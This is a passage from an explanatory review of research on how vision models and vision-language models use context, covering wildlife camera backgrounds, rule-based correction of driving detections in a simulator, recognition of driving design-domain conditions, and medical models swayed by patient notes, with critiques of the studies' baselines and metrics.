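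In a larger test, the researchers trained on wildlife photographs from a camera at one location and tested on photographs from other locations. Another test used PACS, a dataset in which the style of the picture changes. Average accuracy in the unfamiliar settings rose by 8% to 10%, and at one camera location by 25%. These gains may be overstated, because the researchers describe tuning the strengths on validation images but seem to have taken the best settings from a sweep that reports test accuracy.

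CONTXT also requires knowing where a picture was taken and having other images from the same place. Its average over those images includes the animals as well as the scenery, so if most of a camera's pictures show raccoons, subtracting that camera's vector could make raccoons harder to recognise. The method also subtracts the new context whether it is misleading or informative, so someone has to decide separately whether to remove it.

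### Inferring a red light from other cars

Other drivers' behaviour is a useful contextual cue when a signal or an obstacle is hard to see. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, wrote logical rules that use this cue to correct a vision model. The rules imply a red light if the car ahead has stopped at a signal or a group of cars is driving across the intersection. They imply an obstacle if several cars change lanes at the same spot and there is no intersection nearby. When the rules and the vision model disagree, the system uses the result from the rules.

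In tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, the rules raised accuracy on traffic lights in all eight recordings, by 5 to 56 percentage points. But the vision model alone scored below 50% in five of them, on a question with only two answers. The largest gain was from 25.7% to 81.3%. The published rates imply that the light was red in 138 of that recording's 171 frames, so a program that always answered "red" would have scored 80.7%. The rules did add information, because the corrected system also recognised 23 of the 33 frames without a red light. In the recording with the smallest gain, the corrected system still missed about 79% of the frames with a red light.

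The corrected system detected obstacles with 100% accuracy, but in those recordings the other cars always changed lanes and every frame had an obstacle, so a program that always reported an obstacle would have been just as accurate.

In further tests, the system applied the rules only when the vision model was uncertain. In one town, this raised accuracy on traffic lights from 64% to 96%, but the threshold depended on the average uncertainty over the whole recording, which a moving car can't know in advance. When animals of kinds the vision model had never seen stood in the road, the system detected them in 29% of those frames in one town and 33% in another, without false alarms. The vision model alone detected none, but each recording seems to have had fewer than ten such frames.

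Before a real car could use such rules to decide when to rely on context, they would need tests on real roads that count false alarms and include scenes where other vehicles' behavior is misleading. In the San Francisco blackout, for example, the rules would have led a car behind a robotaxi stopped at a dark signal to treat the light as red, and the car behind that one might have done the same. One safeguard would be to let the rules change a "go" to a "stop" but never the reverse, though needless stops also carry risks.

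### Recognising the conditions a car was designed for

A car could also look for conditions that make a cue unreliable, such as worn lane markings. Engineers call the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work its operational design domain. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether four VLMs could recognise such conditions without special training. They collected ten pictures for each of 232 concepts, including road markings, types of weather and hard-to-read signs. The best prompts divided the work among several expert roles, defined the terms and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Some other prompts lowered the share of conditions the models found.

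Each picture has one correct label, and the score counts only whether the model reported it. The score therefore doesn't penalize a model for also reporting conditions that aren't there, although in a car each false report could switch off a useful cue. (A separate test on street scenes did measure false reports.) Most of the pictures were also taken in daylight, and the researchers chose them to show the condition clearly.

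The VLM can itself rely too much on context. One prompt requires the model to name the type of street first and then consider only conditions that suit it. The model then can't report a condition that is unusual for that street, just as a whitelist of local species excludes a species that is unusual for the area.

Before such a model could control a car's use of context, researchers would have to test it at night and in bad weather and make sure it runs fast enough for a moving car. They would also have to show that acting on its output helps, for example by measuring whether a car stays in its lane better if it ignores the markings whenever the model classifies them as worn.

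### Reading the image before the history

The medical equivalent would be a model that interprets the image before it receives the patient's history. A brief search found no trial of this with medical VLMs. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) give a reason to try it in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*. They found that text dominated the models' decisions even when the image contained evidence, and that irrelevant reports strongly influenced the answers. Small changes in prompt wording could also reverse answers that were correct from the image. In the nearest thing to a trial, Lee and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to prefer the image when it disagreed with the note, but the model saw both at once.

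An image-first system could store the probabilities it gets from the image alone, then use the patient's history as a prior. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of patients with and without pneumonia gives an X-ray a 60% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If pneumonia occurs in 10% of patients with this history, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1.5 to 9, or a 14% chance. A false history would still distort the result, but the doctor could see how much the history had changed it.

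This design could also lose some of the benefit of a true history. Berbaum's radiologists gained much less from a history they received after first looking at the image, so a trial should include a version that lets the model examine the image again after it reads the history. Researchers could use MC-CXR's pairs of true and false notes to measure how much each version gains from true notes and loses from false ones.
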